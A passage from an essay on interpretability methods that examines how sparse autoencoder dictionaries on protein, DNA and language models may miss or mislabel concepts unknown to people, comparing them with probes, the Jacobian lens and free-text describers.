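where $C$ is the catalogue of known concepts, provided that the best $F_1$ passes the threshold. If a latent represents a concept outside $C$, it either fits no entry and joins the unmatched latents, along with any noise, or overlaps with an entry enough to take its name. The procedure can't return a new concept.

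*InterPLM* includes a real case of a mislabeled latent. Three latents with similar directions all matched the beta barrels (sheets of protein rolled into a tube) of one family of receptors. One fired almost only on that family and had an F1 of 0.998. The other two fired on beta barrels in general, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611. If the last one fired on every barrel in the family, only about 44% of its activity was on them, yet it still counted as a match. Biologists already have a name for beta barrels, so the wrong label didn't hide anything unknown to people.

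A label can also score well even if it is much broader than the latent. One latent fires on just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. (A domain is a section of a protein that folds as a unit.) Counted by residue, the latent's recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou count a domain as found if the latent fires anywhere in it, which raises both figures to 1. This is reasonable if the latent detects the domain from a small part of it, but the label doesn't explain what is special about those two positions.

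In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) looked systematically for such differences between latents with the same label. They trained their own dictionaries on the same small ESM-2 model and matched the latents to labels from InterPro, which combines many protein databases. They then trained a classifier for each latent to predict where it fires from the local shape of the protein's backbone and some information about its amino acids. Among latents that shared an InterPro label, they could tell 59% to 78% apart, depending on the layer, by which measurements the classifiers relied on. For example, four latents labeled "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain" fired on different parts of that domain. Many of the classifiers predicted poorly, so some of the differences may be noise, but the classifiers for these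 four latents predicted well.

The number of unmatched latents depends heavily on the catalogue and the matching rule. *RumiFold* (2026), which teaches a language model to fold proteins, tested a dictionary of 16,384 latents against more than 9,000 Swiss-Prot annotations. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a dictionary of the same size for another protein model, ESMC. GPT-5 agents had written a description for every latent in that dictionary.

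| Dictionary | Source of labels | Latents with a label |
|---|---|---|
| *RumiFold* | 9,276 Swiss-Prot annotations | 13.7% |
| Small ESM-2, Simon and Zou | 433 Swiss-Prot concepts | 25% in the best layer |
| Small ESM-2, Setlur and colleagues | InterPro labels for whole proteins | 56–57% |
| Small ESM-2, Setlur and colleagues | InterPro, sequence patterns, position and shape together | 87–95% |
| ESMC | Descriptions by GPT-5 agents | 100% |

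The high figure for Setlur and colleagues' combined method is the share of latents whose activity some label predicted better than chance. For 82% to 95% of the latents with a significant link to shape, the predictions scored below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.01. These results do not show that people understand nine latents in ten, and the 86% that *RumiFold* left unlabeled is not a count of unknown biology.

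The catalogues are small. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding each one takes slow laboratory work. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses annotations even earlier, during the autoencoder's training, to push latents toward known concepts. This may give cleaner latents for those concepts, but it biases the dictionary, as well as the labels, toward what people already know.

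Researchers could use old releases of these databases to measure the bias. ESM-2 learns from sequences alone, so they could label its latents with the concepts that Swiss-Prot listed in 2010, for example, and then check the latents against concepts added since. The later additions would stand in for concepts that people lacked. If many of them matched latents that had no label from 2010, the dictionary would contain concepts that the 2010 catalogue could not name. If the matching latents had been given older labels instead, that would be direct evidence for the mislabeling claim.

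### What became of the unmatched latents

Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 randomly chosen latents, whether or not they matched anything in Swiss-Prot. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the latent. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the real values and were hardly better for latents that matched Swiss-Prot well. But Claude also had the database's information about each protein, and it predicted only the latent's highest activity in each one. A description could therefore score well by naming the right family of proteins, without explaining what the latent detects inside them.

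One latent with no match in the Swiss-Prot catalogue responds to a helix built from repeats of six amino acids. Biologists already know this shape as a hexapeptide beta helix, so a latent without a match can still represent something people know.

Most of the discoveries reported in *InterPLM* come from latents that matched a known concept. A latent for the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes, fired strongly on a protein that Swiss-Prot did not mark as having one. A second latent found an enzyme domain that was missing from another protein's Swiss-Prot entry. Both are new examples of known concepts, confirmed by another database, InterPro, which had already recorded them. A third latent suggested where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar-carrying molecule, but Simon and Zou say this needs further validation.

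The confirmation in these cases came from human annotation, so Anthropic goes too far when it cites them in its notes as evidence that "models learn patterns beyond human annotation". Elsewhere in the notes, Anthropic is more careful, calling for validation standards that go beyond matching databases and for laboratory experiments to test whether a latent corresponds to a biological mechanism.

The notes also mention a better candidate for a machine-only concept. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on a larger ESM-2. Some latents with no clear biological meaning helped predict how well Chinese hamster ovary cells, which drug companies use to manufacture proteins, would produce a given protein. These latents are useful for a task and have no name, so they meet most of the definition. They may reflect an unknown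 mechanism, as Anthropic suggests, or a quirk of the proteins in the dataset. Biologists could test which by altering proteins to make the latents more or less active and then measuring production. Adams and colleagues present the latents as a way to generate hypotheses, which fits this evidence.

Researchers found the hamster-cell latents by looking for latents that predict a measured outcome. A search by name would have missed them. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* takes a similar approach to nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The latents associated with a high melting temperature pointed to some known stabilizing features and to residues whose role nobody had characterized. The paper calls these residues candidates, and the researchers had to interpret each latent by hand.

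### Steps that filter out the unfamiliar

Automated labeling scales better than expert analysis, but it can limit the possible answers in advance. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. A language model labeled thousands of latents. For latents that describe single residues, the language model had to pick one of seven categories, such as "burial", "disulfide" or "functional site", and classify the latent as reflecting either a real biological concept or just a type of amino acid. It could also write a short label, but no category was available for a new kind of concept.

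The same study shows that a dictionary can miss things because of which part of a model it is trained on. ESMFold passes ESM-2's activations through a further network, the trunk, which also keeps a vector for every pair of residues. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which residues touch in the folded protein. Adding the trunk's latents to ESM-2's final activations raised the classifier's AUROC by 0.318. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Labels for single residues were already easy to predict without the trunk. A dictionary trained only on ESM-2, like the one in *InterPLM*, would therefore miss much of what ESMFold computes about how residues fit together, however well it reconstructed its own layer.

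Another common shortcut is to label only latents that recur when researchers retrain the autoencoder, which helps to remove artifacts of training. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a model that predicts molecular structures. Filtering by recurrence cut the number of latents evaluated per interpretable one by a factor of 4.4, but it kept just over half of the interpretable latents. It mostly kept those that fire on a given amino acid everywhere and dropped those that fire on it only in a particular context. The full search had found five latents for functional sites, three of them for zinc. These are the latents a biologist would want to see, and the filter discarded four of them.

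### A latent for viral DNA in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit. It reads up to a million DNA letters at once, and its training data covered all domains of life. In *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire describes training a BatchTopK autoencoder on layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter version. The autoencoder has 32,768 latents, according to Anthropic's notes.

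Goodfire tried several layers and concentrated on layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features "on an initial inspection". Choosing a layer this way is streetlight bias, because a layer full of useful latents that nobody recognized would have looked unpromising.

Goodfire and Arc's scientists compared the latents with standard biological concepts, using the same domain-based F1 as *InterPLM*. They found latents for protein-coding regions, the boundaries between coding and noncoding parts of genes, several kinds of RNA, and the helices and sheets in the encoded proteins. The protein structures are impressive for a model trained only on DNA, but all of these concepts are in textbooks. Goodfire's announcement focuses on the latents that matched and doesn't count the rest, so it can't show how much of the dictionary is unfamiliar.

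The best-known latent, number 19746, responds to *prophages*, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. According to Anthropic's notes, it also fired on regions that no database had marked as viral, and some of these contained genes typical of prophages. These would again be new examples of a known concept.

The autoencoder is public, so an outside team could check this latent. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired mostly elsewhere. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

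| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Latent 19746 | 0.636 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Best existing prophage detector | about 0.79 |

The latent does nearly as well as a classifier trained for the task, so the dictionary loses little here. But people know this concept well, and a conventional tool detects it better than Evo 2 does. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens to knowledge that people lack.

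Lindsey and colleagues also examined 305 regions that classifiers from at least two DNA models, rather than the latent, flagged as viral but the reference annotations did not. After reviewing them manually, they judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the rest showed only a weak signal or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. Apparent false alarms are therefore sometimes real finds, but fewer than one in ten of these were convincing. The reviewers looked for genes that viruses are known to carry, so they would probably have rejected a virus unlike any on record.

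### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

When cells die, they release short pieces of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA that included such fragments and their methylation, chemical marks that help control genes. It then used the model's activations to train a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described what the classifier relies on.

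Using probes, Goodfire first found that the activations for a fragment accurately encode both its methylation and its length. It then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

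To test this, they computed seven statistics of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidate measurements for each of 81 people. They kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the data and used them to fit a logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. They built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from, then tested all the classifiers on 25 people from a separate study.

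| Measurements | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some signal, since its interval excludes 0.5. But with 25 people, the intervals are too wide to show that it works better than methylation. Goodfire also warns that length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. The second study used different sample handling, which makes this somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out.

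The claim of a "novel class of biomarkers" comes from the companies, and GEN, a biotechnology trade publication, repeats it without examining it. Goodfire's references show that the measurement is not new. A 2016 study used DNA fragments in blood to infer which tissues they came from, and a 2019 paper in *Nature* examined how DNA in the blood of cancer patients breaks up. The choice of statistics also drew partly on cancer research that linked unusually short fragments to disease. Goodfire makes a narrower claim, citing two reviews, that nobody had systematically applied fragment length to Alzheimer's. The companies themselves ran the test on the 25 people, so it is not an independent replication.

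Any laboratory can measure fragment length, so it is not a machine-only concept even if the finding holds up. Pleiades helped to show that fragment length may be relevant to a particular disease. This is a new connection between familiar concepts, which neither the omission claim nor the mislabeling claim covers. It could still be valuable to medicine, and the dictionary helped find it, because the probes alone had shown that length was available to the classifier but not that the classifier used it.

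The label "fragment length" might also be too simple. The nine latents respond to length in different ways, and Goodfire suggests that the model may encode length with more than one number. The activations for different lengths lie along a curve whose shape changes near 167 DNA letters, the length of the DNA wound around a single nucleosome core (a protein spool that packages DNA) plus a short linker. Goodfire describes the curvature there as lowest in one passage and highest in another. The way a cell dies affects how its DNA breaks, so a latent that responded to how a cell had died would also correlate with length, and we can't tell from the correlation which of the two a latent responds to.

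This success is weak evidence about how often such methods fail. The signal was strong enough for nine latents to account for most of the diagnosis, and simple enough to match a standard measurement. Probes, dictionaries and attribution should all find a signal like that. If the nine latents had tracked something that nobody knew how to measure, Goodfire could not have built a simple classifier from it, and the work might never have become a case report. The hamster-cell latents roughly fit that description, and Anthropic's notes mention them in one sentence.

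The difference in accuracy between Pleiades and the length-only classifier on the same people would be a better guide to what was missed, because it would measure everything Pleiades uses beyond fragment length. GEN reports that Pleiades detects early disease with 89% success, but that figure can't be used for this comparison because it covers Parkinson's as well as Alzheimer's and uses a different measure. Some of the difference probably comes from features biologists already know, since adding methylation and cell types to the length-only classifier raised its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84. Researchers could look for a concept that biologists don't have in whatever difference remained after accounting for those features.

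## Comparisons with methods that need no dictionary or no existing word

Linear probes can test the omission claim because they use the whole activation, including the part that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers can test the mislabeling claim by comparing a latent's label with a longer description or one from a different source.

### Latents against raw activations

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared latents with raw activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and saved the last token's activation at layer 20. For each dictionary probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. As baselines, they trained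 five kinds of classifier on the raw activation.

Anyone who tries many dictionaries and reports the best one will see some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two imaginary researchers, one who could use only the baselines and one who could also use latents. For each task, both researchers pick the method that does best on validation data and are scored on the test data with that method alone. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher picked latents for 14 of the 113 tasks and scored slightly lower on average than the first.

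Latents brought no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples, with one class making up only 5% of the data, or with up to half of the training labels flipped. They might have helped with such poor data, because a short list of meaningful inputs leaves less room for overfitting. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, latents often did worse than raw activations.

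Earlier work at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for latents when it used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which latents outperformed the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from all tokens. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 tasks out of 46, although the paper reports 60 tasks, so the apparent advantage came from very few tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another positive result that relied on last-token baselines, but they caution that this may not fully explain the disagreement. Across eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

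A second large trial, by Wu and colleagues, had a similar outcome. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports that four simple baselines were better than latents at detecting 500 concepts in synthetic texts. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than latents at making a model write about a chosen concept. After these two trials, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would deprioritize research on sparse autoencoders. In a later test of steering a model's output language, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, directions from raw activations scored 84.5 and directions from a dictionary scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

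These results are only weak evidence of omission. An autoencoder computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain more information than the activation, and Peng and colleagues think this probably explains the poor detection scores. We should therefore expect some loss for any concept. Latents can occasionally detect a concept better than the activation because they make information easier to use. Suppose a concept is present when one number in the activation is above 1 or below −1. A linear probe can't separate these cases from the rest with a single threshold, but two latents, one for each side, can.

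The probes also used at most 128 latents. If a concept is spread over 500 latents, such a probe will do badly even if the dictionary has lost nothing. Scores improved when probes used more latents and when dictionaries had a higher $L_0$, but dictionary size made little difference. If the smaller dictionaries had been missing rare concepts, larger ones should have helped. Training a probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ would show whether the concept is spread over many latents or lost in the reconstruction error. The probe should match one trained on $x$ in the first case and do worse in the second.

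Probes on raw activations avoid the bias toward common and strong features that comes from training a dictionary, but people still have to say what to look for, because someone has to label the training examples. The front-page task is a partial exception because its labels record what editors did, and a probe could predict those decisions from cues that nobody has named. In fields where models outperform people, outcomes such as a patient's survival or a won game would work as labels in the same way.

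Results on one of the tasks suggest that human labels can also limit a probe. The task uses CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent often fired on sentences that were labeled grammatical but looked wrong. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label in 25% of cases. In those cases, the latent agreed with the majority considerably more often than a probe trained on the original labels did.

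Overall, however, the latent was only about as accurate as the probe, so its higher accuracy on the 25% of sentences where label and majority disagree must come with lower accuracy on the other 75%. Still, a probe trained on people's labels learns their mistakes too, while an autoencoder is trained without the labels. This could matter a great deal where a model knows better than the people who label its data.

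### The case for dictionaries as tools of discovery

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that sparse autoencoders, though weak tools for acting on known concepts, are powerful for discovering unknown ones. The negative results concern detecting a concept, steering a model toward it and making a model unlearn it. These tasks all start from a concept that someone has specified, and many other methods do them well without a dictionary. But probes and prompts are poorly suited to producing a list of candidate concepts, which a dictionary does without being told what to look for. Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for finding what biases a model's outputs, what predicts health outcomes, and which spurious correlations a predictive model relies on.

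Their first piece of evidence is work on hypothesis generation by Movva, a lead author of both papers. The researchers start with texts and a number for each, such as headlines and how many readers engaged with them. They train a sparse autoencoder on *embeddings*, vectors that summarize whole texts, and look for latents that predict the number. A language model then labels the latents. The labels for headlines include "Economic inequality" and "Protests or actions of dissent", and those for speeches in the US Congress include "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". The second piece of evidence is Anthropic's work on tracing what a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. The latents in that work include one for words that end in "it" and one for rabbits.

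All of these concepts have ordinary names, so they were unknown only in that nobody had listed them in advance. As with DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease, the researchers learned which familiar concepts mattered.

Later data-analysis experiments support the claim about discovery in this weaker sense. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran collections of text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of 65,536 latents fired in each document. To find how two collections differed, they looked for latents that fired in many more documents of one than of the other. They first tested this on film descriptions sorted by genre and on answers written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five latents with the true difference, scoring 1 for the same concept, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The average scores were 0.75 for genres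 and 0.8 for tones.

They then compared answers from xAI's Grok-4 with those of nine other leading models. Using the latents, they found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often, by 20 percentage points. In experiments like this one, using the latents revealed larger differences than asking language models to compare the texts directly, and took between an eighth and half as many tokens.

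They also looked for concepts that occur together unexpectedly. For latents $i$ and $j$, with $p$ the share of documents in which they fire, they computed

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)},$$

which is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that always fire together. Suppose that a latent for Croatian fires in 10 of 1,000 documents and one for emojis in 40, including those 10. The score is $\ln 25 / \ln 100 \approx 0.70$. Jiang and colleagues planted ten Croatian texts full of emojis among ordinary documents, along with other odd combinations. Their method recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the same documents found them only some of the time.

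Each step of this method depends on familiar labels. The researchers discarded pairs whose labels were similar in meaning, to leave out obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet". A wrong label can therefore hide a surprising pair or make an obvious one look surprising. Because some of the original labels were bad, the researchers relabeled the 200 latents that differed most between models. One language model then turned the labels into hypotheses, and another checked each hypothesis against the texts. A latent that tracked something none of these models could describe would have been dropped or given a familiar name.

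A small change could make hypothesis generation more sensitive to unfamiliar concepts. Researchers could predict the outcome twice, once from a latent's activity and once from a judge's reading of its label. If the activity predicted the outcome much better, the latent would contain something useful that the label leaves out. This would not help find concepts missing from the dictionary.

It is also unclear whether discovery needs a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, where the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period. They then found that an ordinary probe could also have revealed the flaw, because it responded most to punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of general text. But they grant that a probe gives only one direction, which may combine several cues, while a dictionary can list the cues separately.

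### Labels that a closer look overturns

The probing trial also produced a clear case of a mislabeled latent. GPT-4o had labeled it "names of researchers and scientific authors", but on its own it reached an AUROC of 0.989 on a task about Italy, so it evidently responds to Italian things. Perhaps the passages GPT-4o saw were full of Italian surnames in citations. In another task, a latent labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. It did not fire on the French phrase at all, so its label should have specified English.

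Kantamneni and colleagues could find these errors because they had sets of examples for Italy and for living rooms. Nobody has such a set for a concept that people lack. Discrimination scoring would expose some errors of this kind without one, but it would not supply a better description.

### What a model can put into words

One possible source is the model's own tendency to say particular words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured this in Anthropic's Claude models with a method they call the *Jacobian lens*. A small change in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, changes the final activation at that token and at later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

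$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's readout matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. This effect is averaged over many contexts, so the lens picks up words that the activation generally makes more likely, even if the model doesn't output them this time. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

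To separate what a model can put into words from the rest, they approximated each activation by a sum of a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the *J-space*. The part of an activation outside it is whatever the best approximation leaves over. The J-space turned out to be small by several measures:

| What the researchers examined | Portion in the J-space |
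|---|---|
| Variance of activations | Never more than 10% |
| Variance of the vector for a concept such as a sport or country | 6–7% (median) |
| Variance of a probe for an unspoken step, such as "spider" | Roughly 10–15% |
| Latents in a sparse autoencoder | About 15% at most |

The last figure excludes latents that mainly trigger the next word.

The small part inside the J-space strongly affects what the model reports. In one experiment, the model thought of an item in a category and then named it. The researchers swapped the item's concept vector for another's, using either the part inside the J-space or the part outside it. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part. The researchers had scaled both parts to the same size, which enlarged the inside part about fourfold relative to the outside part. The comparison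 therefore shows which directions affect reports most, not how much each part normally contributes. In questions with an unspoken step, swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28%, or 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

Most of the model's representation of France lies in the other 90%, so that portion should not be treated as a store of concepts that people lack. The latents outside the J-space mostly track syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the section headers of a paper. People can describe these easily, even though no single word that the model might output corresponds to them.

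The model can also do a lot without the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers kept it from using the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that sentiment classification and multiple-choice answers barely got worse, but translation and multi-step reasoning did. In another test, the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines and broke its lines in the right place, though no number was visible through the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-space. Changing those numbers changed the answer to 65, but a similar change did not affect where the model broke lines.

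A model can therefore use information that isn't in a form it can report at the time. If its advantage over people comes from this kind of practiced recognition, asking it to explain itself might reveal little. The model could report the line length when asked, but line length is a number, and numbers already have words. The researchers did not test a concept that has no word.

Labeling latents with the lens removes the bias that comes from choosing passages and giving them to a describer. One latent had the label "numeric constraints and ranges". The lens instead gives "limit" in several languages, and the latent fires on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane". The label and the lens agree fairly well, and the lens also shows that the model treats these cases as one idea. But the lens outputs only single tokens, so it keeps an extreme form of the bias toward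 existing words. For "photosynthesis" it gives only the fragment "phot". It also produces some lists that the researchers can't interpret. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content they fail to recognize. A search for machine-only concepts could start with these lists, but nobody has studied them systematically.

### Describing activations in free text

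Gurnee and colleagues mention three other methods that describe an activation in whole phrases. Researchers can insert the activation into a prompt and have the model itself describe it, or train a second model to answer questions about activations. They can also train a *natural-language autoencoder*, in which one model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from the text. All three can express relationships that a list of tokens can't, but they take more compute and may produce plausible claims that have no basis in the activation.

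A natural-language autoencoder is trained to produce text that preserves the activation, including any part that a conventional label would miss. But the model that writes the text and the model that reconstructs the activation from it are trained together, so they could come to use familiar words with different meanings. People would then misunderstand sentences that look ordinary. A concept that people lack could therefore still be mislabeled, and the error would be harder to notice.

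Gurnee and colleagues built a describer, the *oracle lens*, that should be less prone to this. It uses a fixed model $r$ that turns any phrase into a direction, based on what activations look like when the model is about to say that phrase. A second model then learns to propose phrases $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that rebuild the activation as

$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i\, r(p_i), \qquad c_i \ge 0.$$

Because $r$ doesn't change while the second model learns, the two models can't develop a shared code. In the researchers' examples from Claude Haiku 4.5, the describer gave ten phrases of four tokens each. At one point in a buggy program, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug, although the model's own continuation was only the next line of code.

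The phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling that makes all directions count equally. As with a dictionary's FVU, we can't tell from the other 69% what is missing. Much of the unexplained variance could be syntax and bookkeeping, and longer phrases or better training might recover some of it.

Free-text describers have no limit on length and don't have to pick an entry from a catalogue or dictionary. They still write in human language, so if that language has no description of a concept, they can at best approximate it by combining familiar phrases.

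### Coining new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for machine concepts, which people and models could then use without spelling out the meaning each time. To teach a language model such a word, they add it to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. Of the two words they tried, one let them control the length of the model's answers and the other made the answers more varied.

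Both words refer to things that people already understand, and the researchers chose them in advance. The experiments show that a model can learn a new word for a behavior people want, but the proposal also needs words for things that the model knows and people don't. To train such a word, researchers first need examples of the concept, which a latent with a doubtful label could supply. They could train a new word on all the passages where the latent fires, including those its label doesn't fit, and test whether the word helps the model more than the label does on problems where the latent is active.

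A new word avoids the false sense of understanding that comes with a familiar label. But people would still have to learn its meaning from examples, as the grandmasters tried to do with AlphaZero's unnamed concept vectors. If they explained the word to themselves as "something like space advantage", they would be relying on a familiar label again.
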